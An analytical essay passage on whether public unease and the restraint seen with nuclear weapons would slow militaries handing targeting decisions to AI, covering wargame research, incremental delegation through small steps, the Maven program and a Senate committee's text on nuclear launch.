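Bad news could turn opinion against AI targeting. Higher civilian death tolls reduced support in almost every experiment, and so did reminders of the law. A disaster that people could clearly trace to a machine might change opinion more than any argument for speed. Minab was a less clear case because the reported errors include old human intelligence as well as AI. Jungherr and colleagues also found that people in Britain and the United States who trusted the United States more were more supportive of military AI, so a war that damages trust in Washington might reduce support for its military AI.

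Public unease is likely to delay handing targeting decisions to AI in peacetime, but to give way when soldiers are dying. It would matter most just after a visible failure, and only if politicians had a specific limit ready to vote on.

### Would caution about nuclear weapons carry over to AI?

Legislators and American military strategists are more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Whether they would also be more reluctant to hand targeting decisions to AI depends on the reasons for their reluctance about nuclear weapons. The table lists the five reasons Pauly found in the records of Cold War wargames and whether each would apply to AI. The judgments about AI are inferences rather than research findings.

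| Reason for nuclear restraint | Would it apply to AI targeting? |
|---|---|
| The enemy might retaliate | Hardly. An enemy has little reason to respond differently because software chose the target, and fear of a faster enemy is a reason to delegate. |
| The weapon is unnecessary or no better | No. Commanders see the software save time every day. |
| The country's standing would suffer | A little. Outsiders can see a nuclear explosion, but they can rarely tell who or what chose a target. |
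| It would be wrong | Possibly. Many people object in principle to machines deciding whom to kill. |
| Other countries would follow | Hardly. Israel, Ukraine and the United States already use AI to help find targets. |

The two most common reasons for restraint in the wargames, retaliation and practicality, are among the weakest reasons for resisting AI targeting. Familiarity might not increase resistance either, since it seems to go with wariness of nuclear weapons but approval of AI. If British MPs reject chemical weapons partly because a treaty bans them, a treaty banning autonomous weapons might make legislators more cautious, but no such treaty exists.

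Delegating targeting to AI can also happen more gradually than using nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike is a single act that everyone will notice, and the person who orders it knows that it breaks with eight decades of practice. A military can delegate targeting in small steps, such as lowering a confidence threshold, shortening a review or making an exception for incoming missiles. Each step offers more speed, and none is obviously the point at which a machine took over.

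Suppose a cabinet would have a 10% chance of accepting a complete handover of targeting decisions to AI if a general proposed it all at once. If the same handover came as ten small changes, and the cabinet had an independent 90% chance of accepting each, all ten would pass about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The chance would be higher if generals could propose a rejected change again a month later. Having ten chances to stop helps the cabinet only if ministers compare each proposal with where they began, not with the previous step.

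Maven began in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts with drone footage. It later began suggesting which weapons could strike a target and presenting commanders with options. Newsbeast reports that it had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and close to 50,000 during the war in Iran.

Nobody seems to have tested the argument by offering one group of officials a full handover and another the same change in stages. If the argument is right, elites should be cautious about delegating decisions that already carry a stigma and less cautious about others. The Senate committee's text fits that pattern. It leaves room for autonomous weapons in general but forbids AI to decide on a nuclear launch. It omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. Under those rules, software could draw up the list of Russian or Chinese sites to destroy, and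 a president with a few minutes to respond would formally make the decision.
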